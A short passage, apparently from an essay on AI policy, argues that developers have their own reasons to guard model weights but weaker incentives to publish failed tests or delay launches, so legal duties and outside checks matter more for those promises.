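One plausible explanation for the contrast is who suffers the harm. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. If that is right, AI companies can be expected to keep some promises better than others without being forced to. A developer that loses its weights loses a valuable asset, so it has its own reasons to guard them, though perhaps not as well as the danger to everyone else would justify. It gains much less from publishing a test that its model failed or from delaying a launch while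 a rival goes ahead, so the case for legal duties and outside checks is much stronger for those promises.
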